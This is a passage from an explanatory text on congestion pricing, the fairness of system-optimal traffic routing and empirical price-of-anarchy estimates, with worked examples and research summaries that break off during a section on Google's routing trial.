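If the number of drivers is fixed, only the difference between the tolls affects which road they choose, so adding the same toll to both roads changes nobody's choice. In Example B, tolls of 20 minutes on the short road and 10 minutes on the long road produce the same split as a toll of 10 minutes on the short road alone. A city that cannot charge on the long road can therefore get the same split by charging only on the short one.

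This no longer holds when people can cancel trips or add new ones, because the level of the tolls then affects how many people drive. Suppose each extra minute of travel time or toll in Example B deters 100 of the 6,000 drivers. The net benefit in the table is the value of the trips to the people who make them minus their travel time. It excludes tolls because the revenue stays in the community.

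| Tolls in Example B, minutes | Drivers on the short road | Drivers on the long road | Time plus toll | Gain in net benefit, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 1,000 | 35.0 | 0 |
| Short road 10 | 3,800 | 1,800 | 39.0 | 14,800 |
| Short road 11.6 | 3,607 | 1,929 | 39.6 | 15,100 |
| Short road 17.5, long road 7.5 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 45.0 | 17,500 |

The last row is the true optimum, at which each driver pays the external delay on the road they use. The row above it has the best toll when the long road must stay free, which economists call second-best pricing. That toll follows from considering one driver whom it pushes off the short road:

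second-best toll = external delay on the short road − s · external delay on the long road

Here s is the share of such drivers who move to the long road instead of cancelling the trip. In this example s is two thirds, so the toll is 18.0 − 2/3 · 9.6 = 11.6 minutes. With fixed demand, s is 1 and the toll is again the difference between the two external delays.

*Product Differentiation on Roads* (Verhoef and Small, 2003) reviews earlier work in which second-best tolls are usually well below those a planner would set if both roads could be tolled, and the gains are often much smaller. Example B loses little of the gain because its short road is much quicker when empty, so most of the benefit comes from splitting traffic better between the roads. The same problem arises wherever a city can charge for only part of a journey. *Second-Best Congestion Pricing in General Networks* (Verhoef, 2000)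 gives a method for calculating the best tolls in such cases, including toll rings, area licences and public parking fees that drivers with private spaces avoid.

### Drivers who value time differently

So far a toll of ten minutes has meant the same sum to everyone. In reality some drivers would pay far more than others to save ten minutes. With a toll on the short road only, a driver takes that road if their value of time is above

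critical value = toll / (long road's time − short road's time)

Drivers with the highest values of time therefore take the tolled road. To reach the optimum in Example A, the planner sets the toll so that 2,000 drivers have a value above the critical one. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 60 cents a minute, the top third begins at 40 cents, and the toll is $4. A planner who used the average of 30 cents would charge $3. About 2,350 drivers would then take the short road, and the toll would still achieve 97 per cent of the possible saving in minutes.

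The right toll is easy to find for two roads, but on a larger network each toll affects many routes. *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) proves that suitable tolls still exist for any network with one origin and one destination, even if every driver on a road is charged the same toll. The only condition on the drivers is that each of them minds paying at least a little. The condition is needed because if more than 2,000 drivers in Example A had an employer who paid every toll, no charge could reduce traffic on the short road to its optimum.

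In their proof, Cole and colleagues imagine an authority that raises the toll, up to some ceiling, on each road with too much traffic and lowers it on each road with too little. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of tolls unchanged. They show that if the ceiling is high enough, traffic under those tolls must be optimal. The proof does not show how to find the tolls, but they also give an efficient way to compute them when there are finitely many types of driver and each road's travel time rises with traffic at a steady or increasing rate.

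Who gains from a toll also depends on how much each driver values time. In Example B with the same spread of values, a toll of $2 puts the 4,000 drivers who value time above 20 cents a minute on the short road. They save five minutes each, and the others lose five. A driver at 60 cents gains $1 after paying the toll, and one who puts no value on time loses nothing. The biggest losers are the drivers at 20 cents, who are $1 worse off on either road. Only the third of drivers above 40 cents gain before any refund, so a toll without one would be hard to pass by vote. Sharing the revenue equally would give each driver $1.33, which is more than anyone loses.

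Verhoef and Small found the same pattern in a model based on the values of time of Dutch commuters. Pricing may hurt people with moderate values of time most, rather than those with the lowest. Observations from two toll experiments in southern California also suggest that value of time is far from perfectly correlated with income.

### The express lanes on State Route 91

On State Route 91 in Orange County, California, a private company built express lanes beside free ones. In June 1997 the peak toll was $2.75. Express-lane trips were on average about 8 minutes quicker over the four-hour afternoon peak, and 12 minutes quicker in the busiest hour. Vehicles with at least three people travelled free until January 1998, when they began to pay half.

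Small and Yan (2001), in *The Value of "Value Pricing" of Roads*, fitted a two-road model to this toll and time saving. In the model, two thirds of the capacity had no toll, the two roads were equally fast when empty, and delay grew with the fourth power of traffic. A 1 per cent rise in the cost of a trip cut the number of trips by a third of a per cent. The first results are for drivers with almost identical values of time.

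| Policy | Toll | Express lanes, miles per hour | Free lanes, miles per hour | Gain per vehicle, cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Best toll on the express lanes only | $0.73 | 45 | 39 | 4 |
| Most profitable toll on the express lanes | $2.76 | 60 | 33 | −45 |
| Best tolls on all lanes | $3.89 | 50 | 50 | 61 |

The most profitable toll, which was close to the one drivers paid, was worse than no toll. It kept the express lanes fast by crowding the free ones. Since the lanes were equally fast when empty, identical drivers had nothing to gain from an uneven split. The only benefit came from the few trips the toll discouraged.

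The same danger exists in Example B, even though the short road there is much quicker when empty. A private owner of that road would earn most by charging a toll worth 25 minutes. Only 2,500 drivers would pay it, the long road would take 47.5 minutes, and total travel time would rise from 210,000 to 222,500 vehicle-minutes. Knight's argument that a private owner would charge the ideal toll holds in Example A because the long road there never slows down.

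Pricing looks better when drivers differ in how much they value their time. Small and Yan thought the most realistic case was one where the values of time of their two groups differ by as much as the average value. In that case, the best toll on the express lanes more than doubled and achieved between a sixth and a third of the gain from tolling all lanes, but the most profitable toll still did harm. When they also let full carpools use the express lanes free, assuming a full carpool's time was worth three times as much as another vehicle's, the best toll achieved 57 per cent of that gain and the most profitable one 43 per cent.

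The toll, the time saving and the share of carpools come from observations of the road, but the gains and losses are calculations that depend heavily on assumptions about who uses the lanes. The case therefore does not establish whether the express lanes helped, but it does show that drivers will pay for a quicker road beside a free one, and that the owner of toll lanes has reason to want the free lanes congested. The company that operated the State Route 91 lanes sued to stop the widening of parallel roads, and the dispute led opponents to question whether the lanes should have a toll at all.

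### Combining tolls with advice or paid priority

A toll can make drivers more willing to follow route advice, and advice can reduce the toll a city needs. If drivers in Example A will follow advice to take a route up to 10 per cent worse than the alternative, counting time and toll, a toll worth 7.3 minutes, rather than 10, is enough to keep traffic at the optimum.

In *Pricing is All You Need to Improve Traffic Routing*, Tang, Ozbay and Jin (2025) simulate a main road and a local street whose drivers follow advice only some of the time. The main road can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour and the street 2,000, so the planner directs two thirds of drivers to the main road. When the roads are empty and there is no toll, 27 per cent of drivers sent to the street obey under the assumed formula, and about 90 per cent of all drivers end up on the main road. At the toll that worked best, 88 per cent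 obey, and the main road gets close to its intended two thirds. Queues grow without limit if the toll is too low, and also if it is too high, because it then drives away people whom the planner wants on the main road. The less predictable drivers' compliance is, the higher the toll has to be. These figures rest on assumed behaviour, not data from drivers.

A city could also make payment optional. In the model of Li and colleagues, every road offers a paid priority service, and drivers who buy it go ahead of those who don't. Li and colleagues prove that when travel time is a straight-line function of traffic, fees equal to the external delay lead to the optimal traffic on every road.

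In Example A, the 2,000 cars on the short road would pass one after another, with trips of 10 to 30 minutes and an average of 20. If all the drivers buy priority for a fee worth ten minutes, each bears an average of 30 minutes in travel time and fee combined. A driver who refuses goes last and also takes 30 minutes, so although payment is optional, refusing saves nothing. If some drivers on the short road paid nothing and were better off for it, others would switch from the long road until everyone on the short road had to pay or wait. The fee also has to suit the road. Li and colleagues construct networks on which the best single fee for all roads leaves a price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 4/3, because any one fee is too high for some routes and too low for others.

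### Tolls when the number of drivers changes

On two parallel roads, a fixed toll can be right for any number of drivers. If the delay on both roads grows with the same power p of traffic, the optimal difference between the tolls is

toll difference = (a2 − a1) · p / (p + 1)

where a1 and a2 are the times on the empty roads. The number of drivers does not appear. In Examples A and B, p is 1 and the difference is always 10 minutes. With fourth-power delays it would be 16. A planner who mistakes the shape of the curve still gets much of the benefit. If the delay on the short road in Example A really grows with the fourth power, a toll of 10 minutes achieves 79 per cent of the possible saving. In the reverse case, a toll of 16 minutes on the original road achieves 64 per cent.

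The level of the tolls matters when people can cancel trips, but the formula does not help set it. With 12,000 drivers in Example B, the external delays at the optimum are 35 and 25 minutes instead of 20 and 10, though the difference is still 10 minutes.

On city networks, marginal-cost tolls set for one level of demand can send too much traffic over bottlenecks when demand shifts. Paul, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing*, add a fixed penalty on links that join busy junctions and have few short detours. They identify these links mainly from the map, so the penalty needs no new traffic counts. In simulations of eight real networks, they kept the tolls fixed while raising demand up to threefold and compared bottleneck traffic with the optimum for each level. When demand rose everywhere, the penalty reduced the gap between bottleneck traffic and the optimum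 by 22 to 29 per cent on four networks, compared with the tolls alone. It made little difference on two others, and on Sioux Falls and Chicago the best penalty was zero. The worst-case total travel time changed by less than 0.25 per cent in either direction.

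## Who is sent the longer way, and how the burden can be shared

At the system optimum of both examples, the long road takes ten minutes more than the short one, and some drivers have to take it every morning. A toll on the short road lets drivers decide for themselves whether saving ten minutes is worth the money, but a planner who steers them without a toll has to decide who takes the long road.

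### How unequal the optimum can be

The unfairness ratio is the travel time of the slowest road in use divided by that of the fastest. It is 1 at the user equilibrium. At the system optimum it is 30/20 = 1.5 in Example A, 40/30 = 1.33 in Example B and 60/30 = 2 in Pigou's network.

The ratio has a ceiling because all roads in use have the same marginal cost at the optimum. Suppose travel times are polynomials of degree p at most, without negative coefficients. The external delay on a road is then at most p times its travel time, so the marginal cost m is between 1 and p + 1 times the travel time. The slowest road therefore takes at most m minutes and the quickest at least m/(p + 1), which gives

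unfairness ratio ≤ p + 1

The argument also works for routes through a network, because travel times and external delays both add up along a route. At the optimum, the slowest route in use between two points takes at most twice as long as the fastest if travel times rise linearly with traffic, and at most five times as long under the fourth-power formula. Pigou's network reaches this limit. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, its drivers need 12 minutes at the optimum and those on the highway need 60.

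Real roads take time even when empty, which lowers the limit on the ratio. The external delay is at most p times the part of the trip time that congestion causes, so the ratio is at most 1 + p·c, where c is congestion's share of the travel time on the quickest road. In Example A, c is one half and the ratio of 1.5 equals the limit. If congestion at most doubles the time on each road, the limit is 1.5 for straight-line travel times and 3 for the fourth-power formula.

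A planner can sometimes lower the ratio without changing the traffic on any road. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two copies of Pigou's network are joined end to end. At the optimum, half of the drivers take the highway in each copy. If the same people take both highways, they travel for two hours and the others for one. If each driver takes one highway and one narrow road, everyone travels for an hour and a half.

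### Slower than before, or slower than others

A driver on the long road may complain that the trip takes longer than it did at the user equilibrium, or that other people now get there sooner. In Example A only the second complaint is justified, because the long road takes 30 minutes at both splits. In Example B both complaints are justified, because the long road takes 40 minutes, compared with 35 at the equilibrium and 30 on the short road.

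Roughgarden proved in *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* that the same ceiling applies to a driver's loss compared with the equilibrium. Suppose a driver's trip at the optimum took more than p + 1 times as long as at the equilibrium. The marginal cost of every route in use would then be at least as high as that trip's time. Every trip takes at least 1/(p + 1) of its route's marginal cost, so everyone would be slower than at the equilibrium, and the split could not be the optimum.

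Roughgarden's example shows that a large loss for a few drivers may bring the group only a small gain. Suppose the highway in Pigou's network takes 118.8 minutes instead of 60. At the equilibrium everyone uses the narrow road and takes an hour. At the optimum, 1 per cent of drivers, whom Roughgarden calls "martyrs", take the highway. Their travel time nearly doubles, while the others save 36 seconds each. Averaged over all drivers, the saving is about a third of a second.

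When all drivers make the same trip, the gap between drivers at the optimum is always larger than the worst loss compared with the equilibrium, unless everyone's travel time at the optimum is the same. Su and colleagues prove this from the fact that the quickest route at the optimum cannot be slower than the equilibrium trip. They also propose a third measure, the average travel time divided by the quickest, because a ratio based on the slowest route does not depend on how many people take it. If the number of drivers in Example A rises from 6,000 to 24,000, 22,000 of them take the long road at the optimum. The unfairness ratio is still 1.5, but the average measure rises from 1.33 to 1.46.

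### Capping the detour

The most common way to share the burden is to rule out long detours and then minimise total travel time over the remaining routes. Valentina Morandi's review, *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021), describes this as the most active line of research on fair versions of the optimum. It began with a short 2000 paper by Jahn, Möhring and Schulz. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues tested the idea on real road networks in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (2002). They gave each road a fixed length in advance and allowed a route only if it was at most, say, 2 per cent longer than the shortest one for the same trip.

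The effect of a cap depends on how length is defined. In his thesis, Stier-Moses, one of the co-authors, reports tests on Neukölln, a district of Berlin. When length was the travel time on empty roads, caps below 40 per cent produced more total travel time than the equilibrium. The same happens in Example A, where the empty long road takes three times as long as the short one. Any cap below 200 per cent puts all 6,000 drivers on the short road, which then takes 40 minutes. If length is instead the travel time at the user equilibrium, the equilibrium always satisfies the cap, so the result cannot be worse than it.

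With a 2 per cent cap based on equilibrium travel times, the computed routes kept between 61 and 94 per cent of the possible saving on seven networks. These shares are approximate because the algorithm stopped within half a per cent of the best total travel time. The table gives the unfairness ratio that 1 per cent of drivers exceeded, with and without the cap.

| Network | Share of the possible saving with the cap | Ratio with the cap | Ratio without the cap |
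|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrichshain (Berlin) | 67% | 1.65 | 2.06 |
| Neukölln (Berlin) | 68% | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| Berlin | 61% | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| Chicago, simplified | 84% | 1.12 | 1.24 |

In Neukölln, 4.5 per cent of drivers took at least a tenth longer than the quickest driver on the same trip, compared with 15.3 per cent at the full optimum. Only 0.3 per cent took a tenth longer than they had at the equilibrium, compared with 4.6 per cent at the full optimum.

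A 2 per cent cap can leave some drivers 30 per cent slower than others because it applies to travel times at the equilibrium, which change once the planner moves traffic. In both examples the two roads take equally long at the equilibrium, so the cap excludes neither road, and the planner can impose the full optimum, with a ten-minute gap between them. Such a cap removes detours that hardly anyone would have chosen, but does little about unequal travel times on roads that were already in use.

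*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) caps the ratio of the times that drivers experience. An assignment under this cap is probably hard to compute exactly for a large network, since even the version with fixed lengths is NP-hard. The cap also gives up more of the saving. In Example A, a cap of 10 per cent on experienced times works like a tolerance of 10 per cent and achieves 47 per cent of the saving.

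Su and colleagues instead cap the average travel time relative to that of the quickest route. With a 10 per cent cap, the planner in Example A can move 1,000 drivers and achieve 75 per cent of the saving, and the long road is then 20 per cent slower than the short one. Su and colleagues prove that on parallel roads this cap always gives a lower total travel time than the same cap on the slowest route, unless both already reach the optimum. But an average can hide a few very long trips. In Roughgarden's example, the average trip is only 1 per cent longer than the quickest, although drivers on the highway take twice as long as everyone else.

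Companies that run navigation apps are also interested in this problem. *Fairness and Optimality in Routing*, by Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, three of them at Google Research, studies whether routes can be almost fair and nearly optimal when each traveller has several to choose from.

### Choosing who goes

Caps limit how much a driver can lose, but they don't determine which drivers take the longer road. A planner could choose the people who value their time least. Suppose values of time in Example B range evenly from 0 to 60 cents a minute. If the planner chooses the 2,000 long-road drivers at random, they lose time worth $3,000 each morning and the other 4,000 gain time worth $6,000. If the 2,000 with the lowest values take the long road, the loss falls to $1,000 and the gain rises to $8,000. The net benefit rises from $3,000 to $7,000, with the same traffic on each road.

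A toll sorts drivers this way by itself. Without one, the planner has to ask people how much of a hurry they are in, and nothing stops them from exaggerating. With a toll, though, poorer drivers would probably take the long road more often, and the same people would take it every day.

The planner could also send the drivers who lose the fewest minutes by taking the long road. In a real city, that road may add two minutes to the trip of a commuter whose office is near it and ten minutes to someone else's. Taking either car off the short road saves the other drivers the same amount of time. This choice does not depend on income, but it also puts the burden on the same people every day.

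### Paying people to take the long road

Money can make up for the lost time. Suppose drivers value a minute at 30 cents, and the revenue from a $3 toll on the short road is shared equally among all drivers. In Example A, each short-road driver then pays a net $2 and each long-road driver receives $1. In Example B, each short-road driver pays a net $1 and each long-road driver receives $2. In both examples, everyone has the same combined cost in time and money, and it is lower than at the user equilibrium.

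Paying the long-road drivers without charging the others is much more expensive for the city. It has to offer each of them the full $3, which comes to $12,000 a morning in Example A for a time saving worth $6,000. The offer would also attract people who now travel by train.

Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, object to priced roads because richer drivers could buy the quick route every day. They also doubt that money would satisfy people whom the routing repeatedly disadvantages.

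### Credits that nobody can sell

Several researchers have proposed non-tradable credits, often called karma. Drivers spend credits to use the quick road and earn them by taking the slow one, but cannot buy or sell them. In Example A, drivers could spend two credits for each trip on the short road and earn one for each trip on the long road. The 2,000 short-road drivers then spend as many credits as the other 4,000 earn, and each person can take the short road one day in three. In Example B the numbers are reversed, so drivers spend one credit on the short road and earn two on the long road.

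Credits let people choose which days they take the short road. Suppose a driver in Example A values a minute at 60 cents on one day in three and at 15 cents on the other two. The ten minutes that the short road saves are worth $6 on the urgent day, but an average of only $3 on a day chosen at random. The system works well only if different people have their urgent days at different times. If everyone is in a hurry on Monday, two thirds of them still have to take the long road.

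Most karma proposals set the price by auction. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that such an auction reaches the system optimum only with the right settings, which are hard to choose without knowing the population. Drivers also have to reveal how urgent each trip is. Credits are of little use to a visitor who has none and will not return to spend any they earn.

### Taking turns

A rota can share the burden without prices. If the drivers in Example B form three groups of 2,000, and a different group takes the long road each day, each driver has two trips of 30 minutes and one of 40. The average is 33.3 minutes, compared with 35 at the user equilibrium. In Example A two groups take the long road each day, and the average is 26.7 minutes compared with 30. Traffic is at the system optimum every morning, and after three days everyone has spent the same time on the road.

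Hoffmann and colleagues call such a rota a Wardropian cycle and prove that one always exists for people making the same trip. The drivers can be listed in order of route. Each day everyone moves up one place, the person at the top goes to the bottom, and each driver takes the route that belongs to their new place. After as many days as there are drivers, every driver has used each route as often as every other driver. If the numbers of drivers on the routes have a common divisor greater than 1, everyone can move up by that many places each day, which shortens the cycle. In Example A the greatest common divisor of 2,000 and 4,000 is 2,000, so the cycle takes three days.

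A small change in the number of drivers on each road can make the cycle much longer. If the optimum put 2,001 drivers on the short road and 3,999 on the long one, the largest common divisor would be 3, and the cycle would last 2,000 days, or about ten years of commuting. Hoffmann and colleagues computed cycles for 2,078 pairs of places in Barcelona. The median length was 11 days, but 5 per cent took more than 90 days and the longest took 777.

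They therefore also tested a simpler rule that does not try to make everyone exactly equal. Each day the planner ranks drivers by how far their total travel time exceeds the average, and gives the quickest routes to those with the largest excess. In Barcelona, an index based on squared differences from the average fell to 16 per cent of its first-day value after five days and to 7 per cent after ten. Sioux Falls, Anaheim and a Berlin network did about as well or better, but in eastern Massachusetts the index was still at 16 per cent after ten days. These results come from simulations in which traffic is the same every day and every driver takes the assigned route. The differences to even out were also small. In Barcelona, the slowest and quickest routes were less than a minute apart for 80 per cent of the pairs.

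Rotation cannot help a group whose average trip is slower at the optimum than at the equilibrium, because taking turns only spreads the loss within the group. This was true of 17.5 per cent of the pairs in Barcelona. It is also true of the 15 through drivers in the three-town example, because the optimum sends all of them the slower way. Hoffmann and colleagues propose requiring that no pair be worse off on average, but they leave the method of computing such a split to later work.

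### Why a driver might break the rota

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that drivers would join willingly, because each averages less time than at the user equilibrium. But a driver who leaves while everyone else stays does not go back to the equilibrium travel time. In Example A, that driver can take the short road every day and travel for 20 minutes, while the members average 26.7. On two mornings out of three, a member has to pass up a ten-minute saving.

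Hoffmann and colleagues mention monitoring and expulsion as possible sanctions. Expulsion is no punishment on open roads, since an expelled driver can still use the short road whenever he likes. It would work if the short road admitted only members, or if a central operator chose routes for self-driving cars. They mainly have the self-driving case in mind.

A rota can still benefit its members if some drivers defect. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 drivers in Example A always take the short road, and the planner sends only 1,000 members along it each day to keep the split optimal. The members then average 28 minutes, still two minutes less than at the equilibrium. With 2,000 defectors, the members take the long road every day and gain nothing. In Example B, the members' advantage also disappears at 2,000 defectors. Each member who leaves makes membership less attractive for those who remain, so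 a rota could start to collapse with far fewer defectors.

Irregular commuters are easier to include. Under the ranking rule a person can miss days and return with the same balance, and the planner can draw lots for someone who drives only once. To keep the balances, the operator has to record which route each driver took, and drivers have to trust it to do so honestly. Some people may also dislike a trip that takes 20 minutes one day and 30 the next, even if they know the schedule in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues did not survey drivers, and they say a separate study is needed to find out which rotas people accept.

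### Whether people learn to take turns by themselves

Small groups sometimes learn to take turns without a planner. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues (2005) had groups of two and four people play a two-road game over many rounds. The players tended towards equal travel times at first, but later they often began to alternate between the roads, which gave the group its best total travel time and each player an equal share of the quick road.

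Alternating is much easier to discover in a pair than in a large group. Two players who should be on different roads can split up in only two ways. In the Bonn experiment, 7 of the 18 students would have had to take the side road in each round, and there are 31,824 ways to choose them. The students also had almost nothing to gain by alternating.

Cheating is also harder to notice in a large group. In a pair, the other player sees at once that someone has taken the short road out of turn, and can retaliate. In Example A, one more car delays each driver on the short road by 0.3 seconds, which is too little to notice. The laboratory result is therefore good evidence that people find turn-taking acceptable, but weak evidence that thousands of commuters would start taking turns without an app or an operator to organise it.

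### Whether to tell the driver

An app can also send people the slower way without telling them, and researchers disagree about whether any driver should take a slower route for the sake of others. Hall, cited by Stier-Moses, wrote in 1996 that traveller information should be first of all "a service to the public". In Hall's view it should move traffic towards the user equilibrium, so an app could warn drivers about a jam but should not give anyone a slower route to help others.

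Beccaria and Bolelli argued in 1991 for minimising an objective of the whole community "with individual needs as constraints". Jahn and colleagues based their cap on that idea. They expected very few drivers to give up a short route for the community, so they limited the sacrifice instead of asking drivers to agree to it. In their scheme, drivers do not need to know which lengths the cap uses, and the system assigns the permitted routes at random.

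Hoffmann and colleagues reject central routing that ignores what individuals lose, which they think liberal societies would not accept. They want the operator to show drivers every day how long their trips took and how long they would have taken at the user equilibrium.

The case for not telling drivers that they are being sent the longer way is strongest on a road like the long one in Example A, where nobody is slower than before. Even there, a driver who asked for the quickest route and got one that takes ten minutes longer can object that the app misled him, whatever the traffic would have been without it. The case is weaker in Example B, where the 1,000 people who already used the long road also lose five minutes. They may not have the app, and its users cannot consent on their behalf.

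An operator could publish a rule, for example that it sometimes recommends a route up to 10 per cent slower, without marking each trip. Users could then decide whether to accept the rule, but they would not know on which mornings it affected them. Marking every trip is more open, but the operator can then count only on the drivers who still comply. If drivers in Example A accept a route at most 10 per cent slower, an honest operator can save only about 9,400 vehicle-minutes a morning. Hiding the extra time from them could save another 10,600, until enough of them try the short road and find out how quick it is.

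## Evidence from city networks and navigation apps

Examples A and B use invented roads, so their prices of anarchy of 1.125 and 1.05 don't measure inefficiency in any real city. To calculate the ratio for a city, researchers need to know which trips people make, how much each road slows as it fills, and which routes drivers choose. They can rarely observe all of this, so they estimate the missing parts with models. Three groups of researchers did this for Boston and got ratios of about 1.05, 1.3 and 1.5.

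### Three estimates for Boston

The middle figure comes from Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*. They mapped 246 segments of the main roads in Boston and Cambridge and calculated both splits for traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The ratio peaked at 1.30 with 10,000 vehicles an hour, so the best routing would cut total travel time by 23 per cent. The same method gave peaks of 1.28 for one trip across New York and 1.24 for one across London. They also found Braess's paradox in all three cities. In heavy traffic, closing any one of six roads in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York would shorten the average trip.

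Youn and colleagues made two assumptions that probably make these ratios too high. They let the delay on each road grow with the tenth power of traffic, where planners commonly use the fourth. In Example A, replacing the short road's straight-line delay with a fourth-power curve raised the price of anarchy from 1.125 to 1.31, and a tenth-power curve fitted to the same travel times would raise it to 1.47. Youn and colleagues also left out everyone not making the one trip they studied, so the alternative routes were emptier than they would be in a real rush hour.

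The highest figure is based on measured speeds. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts for every minute of 2012. They converted the speeds into traffic volumes and assumed that these volumes were a user equilibrium. They used the volumes to infer how many people travel between each pair of places and how travel times rise with traffic, then calculated the system optimum for the same trips. For the evening peak in April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks of different sizes. On the middle-sized network it was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others.

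Using measured speeds does not make this the most reliable estimate. Zhang and colleagues converted the speeds to volumes with a simple traffic model, whose accuracy they say is limited. Their ratio also compares these volumes with an optimum calculated for estimated trips. If the estimates miss some trips, the optimum carries too little traffic and its travel times are too short, which raises the ratio even if drivers are choosing well. The daily ratios on the middle-sized network showed no obvious relation to those on the largest, although the largest contains it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra routes in the larger network, but errors in the estimated trips could have the same effect.

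Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, found the lowest figure for Boston. They used mobile phone records to estimate who drives where in the morning peak in five urban areas, then calculated the equilibrium and the optimum for all these trips together. The table gives average travel times in minutes.

| Urban area | Empty roads | User equilibrium | System optimum | Price of anarchy | Share of congestion delay due to selfish choice |
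|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 1.08 | 18% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 1.08 | 21% |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.05 | 16% |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 1.07 | 27% |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.06 | 28% |

Perfect coordination would save the average commuter between one and three minutes. Çolak and colleagues point out that travel times vary by more than this because of weather, events and traffic lights. At least 70 per cent of the congestion delay in each city would remain, because there are too many cars for the roads, whichever routes drivers take.

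The trips modelled by Çolak and colleagues generally took longer than an online map service reported for the same journeys. They suggest that real drivers may be somewhere between the equilibrium and the optimum, in which case the possible saving is smaller still. The modelled trips would also take longer if the model overstated the traffic or the delay it causes.

### Whether the low estimates depend on the hour

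The price of anarchy is close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic, so a study could find a low ratio by looking at the wrong level of demand. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss of Efficiency Caused by Agents’ Uncoordinated Routing in Transport Networks*, checked this for three counties in the San Francisco Bay Area. They took commuting trips from census data, calculated the ratio for the morning peak, and scaled the number of trips up and down. In San Francisco the ratio was highest at the actual level of traffic, at 1.041, and fell to about 1.02 with half as many trips and 1.01 with twice as many. The highest ratios in Santa Clara and Alameda were 1.043 and 1.033, both at 80 per cent of actual traffic.

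So these ratios are low even at the worst level of demand, and the 1.3 for Boston must be higher mostly because Youn and colleagues assumed steeper curves and a single trip. A ratio of 1.041 in San Francisco still means more than 1,000 extra hours of driving during one hour of the morning peak.

Xu and colleagues found a lower price of anarchy than the 1.08 that Çolak and colleagues report for the whole Bay Area. One likely reason is that they treated each county separately and fixed where commuters enter and leave it. Drivers in their model cannot switch bridges, so a planner has less to improve.

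For a whole city at rush hour, a ratio between 1.03 and 1.08 therefore looks more plausible than 1.3 or 1.5. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) still cites both higher figures as evidence that uncoordinated drivers can have considerably longer trips.

The price of anarchy also becomes harder to define when travellers differ. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) studies 14,178 trips on a simplified network of Zurich under various tolls per kilometre. The toll at which inefficiency is greatest depends on how the analyst compares costs between groups of travellers.

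### What commuters in Singapore actually do

All of these estimates assume that drivers are at a user equilibrium. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, instead used real trips in Singapore, where thousands of school students carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. They compared the students' morning journeys with the best times that Google's directions service offered, and put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22 for all students and between 1.40 and 1.94 for those who travelled by car.

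The lower end of each range compares the students' trips with the quickest route in heavy traffic. At a perfect user equilibrium every driver is on the quickest route, so this ratio would be 1 however much time selfish choice wasted. A ratio above 1 means that some students took slower routes than necessary, or that the sensors and the directions service measured trips differently. The upper end compares the trips with the quickest route in light traffic, and no planner could give everyone those travel times at once.

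Later the same year, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) kept only the comparison with uncongested roads in *Routing Games in the Wild*. The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars, and they treat it as an upper limit on the price of anarchy. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues read the earlier range for Singapore in the same way and conclude that the true value is definitely below 4/3. That does not follow for drivers, because the average includes many students on trains and buses, and congestion hardly affects their trips. For car trips alone, the data are compatible with any value from 1 to 1.86.

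The Singapore data are more useful for judging whether traffic settles. About 94 per cent of students who used the same means of transport every day also took the same route every day. Yet journeys often differed considerably among students who lived near one another, left at about the same time and went to the same school by similar means. On average, the other students in each group took about six minutes longer than the quickest, for a typical trip of 29 minutes. Some of this gap comes from differences in walking distance and departure time. The rest suggests that people settle into routes that are good enough, and that many would have a shorter trip if they knew more.

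In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) also found from the sensors that nearly 80 per cent of commuters used a route that, on empty roads, would take less than twice as long as the quickest one. In Pigou's network the highway takes infinitely longer than the narrow road when both are empty, so hardly anyone would consider it. If drivers consider only routes within this factor of two, the highest possible price of anarchy for fourth-power delays falls from 2.15 to 1.70, and to 1.37 if the routes share no sections. For straight-line travel times and routes that share no sections, it falls from 1.33 to 1.14.

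Examples A and B also fail this test, because their long road takes three times as long as the short one when both are empty. Most Singapore commuters would probably not consider the long road until the short one was badly congested. A more typical pair of roads would differ less in travel time when empty, so fewer drivers would need to move and they could save less time.

### Google's trial in ten US cities

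Google tested steering on real drivers in a six-month experiment in ten large US cities (Arora and Kreidieh 2026, *The power of collaboration*). In each city it chose about 100 regularly congested road segments. On treated days, Google Maps added a penalty to these segments when it calculated routes, so it preferred an alternative if one existed with a similar travel time on similar kinds of road. On the other days it calculated routes as usual. Fewer than 2 per cent of trips received a different recommendation.

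The penalty works like a toll that counts only in the app's route calculations. Zhang and colleagues had proposed a more thorough version, in which navigation apps would replace the travel time on every road with its marginal cost. Google penalized only the segments that seemed to matter most.

Google tested the new routes on whole cities on alternate days, rather than on some drivers and not others. If only half the drivers had received the new routes, the other half would also have had quicker roads, and comparing the two groups would have hidden the benefit. Comparing days captures the effect on all road users, including those without the app.

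| Outcome on treated days | Median change |
|---|---|
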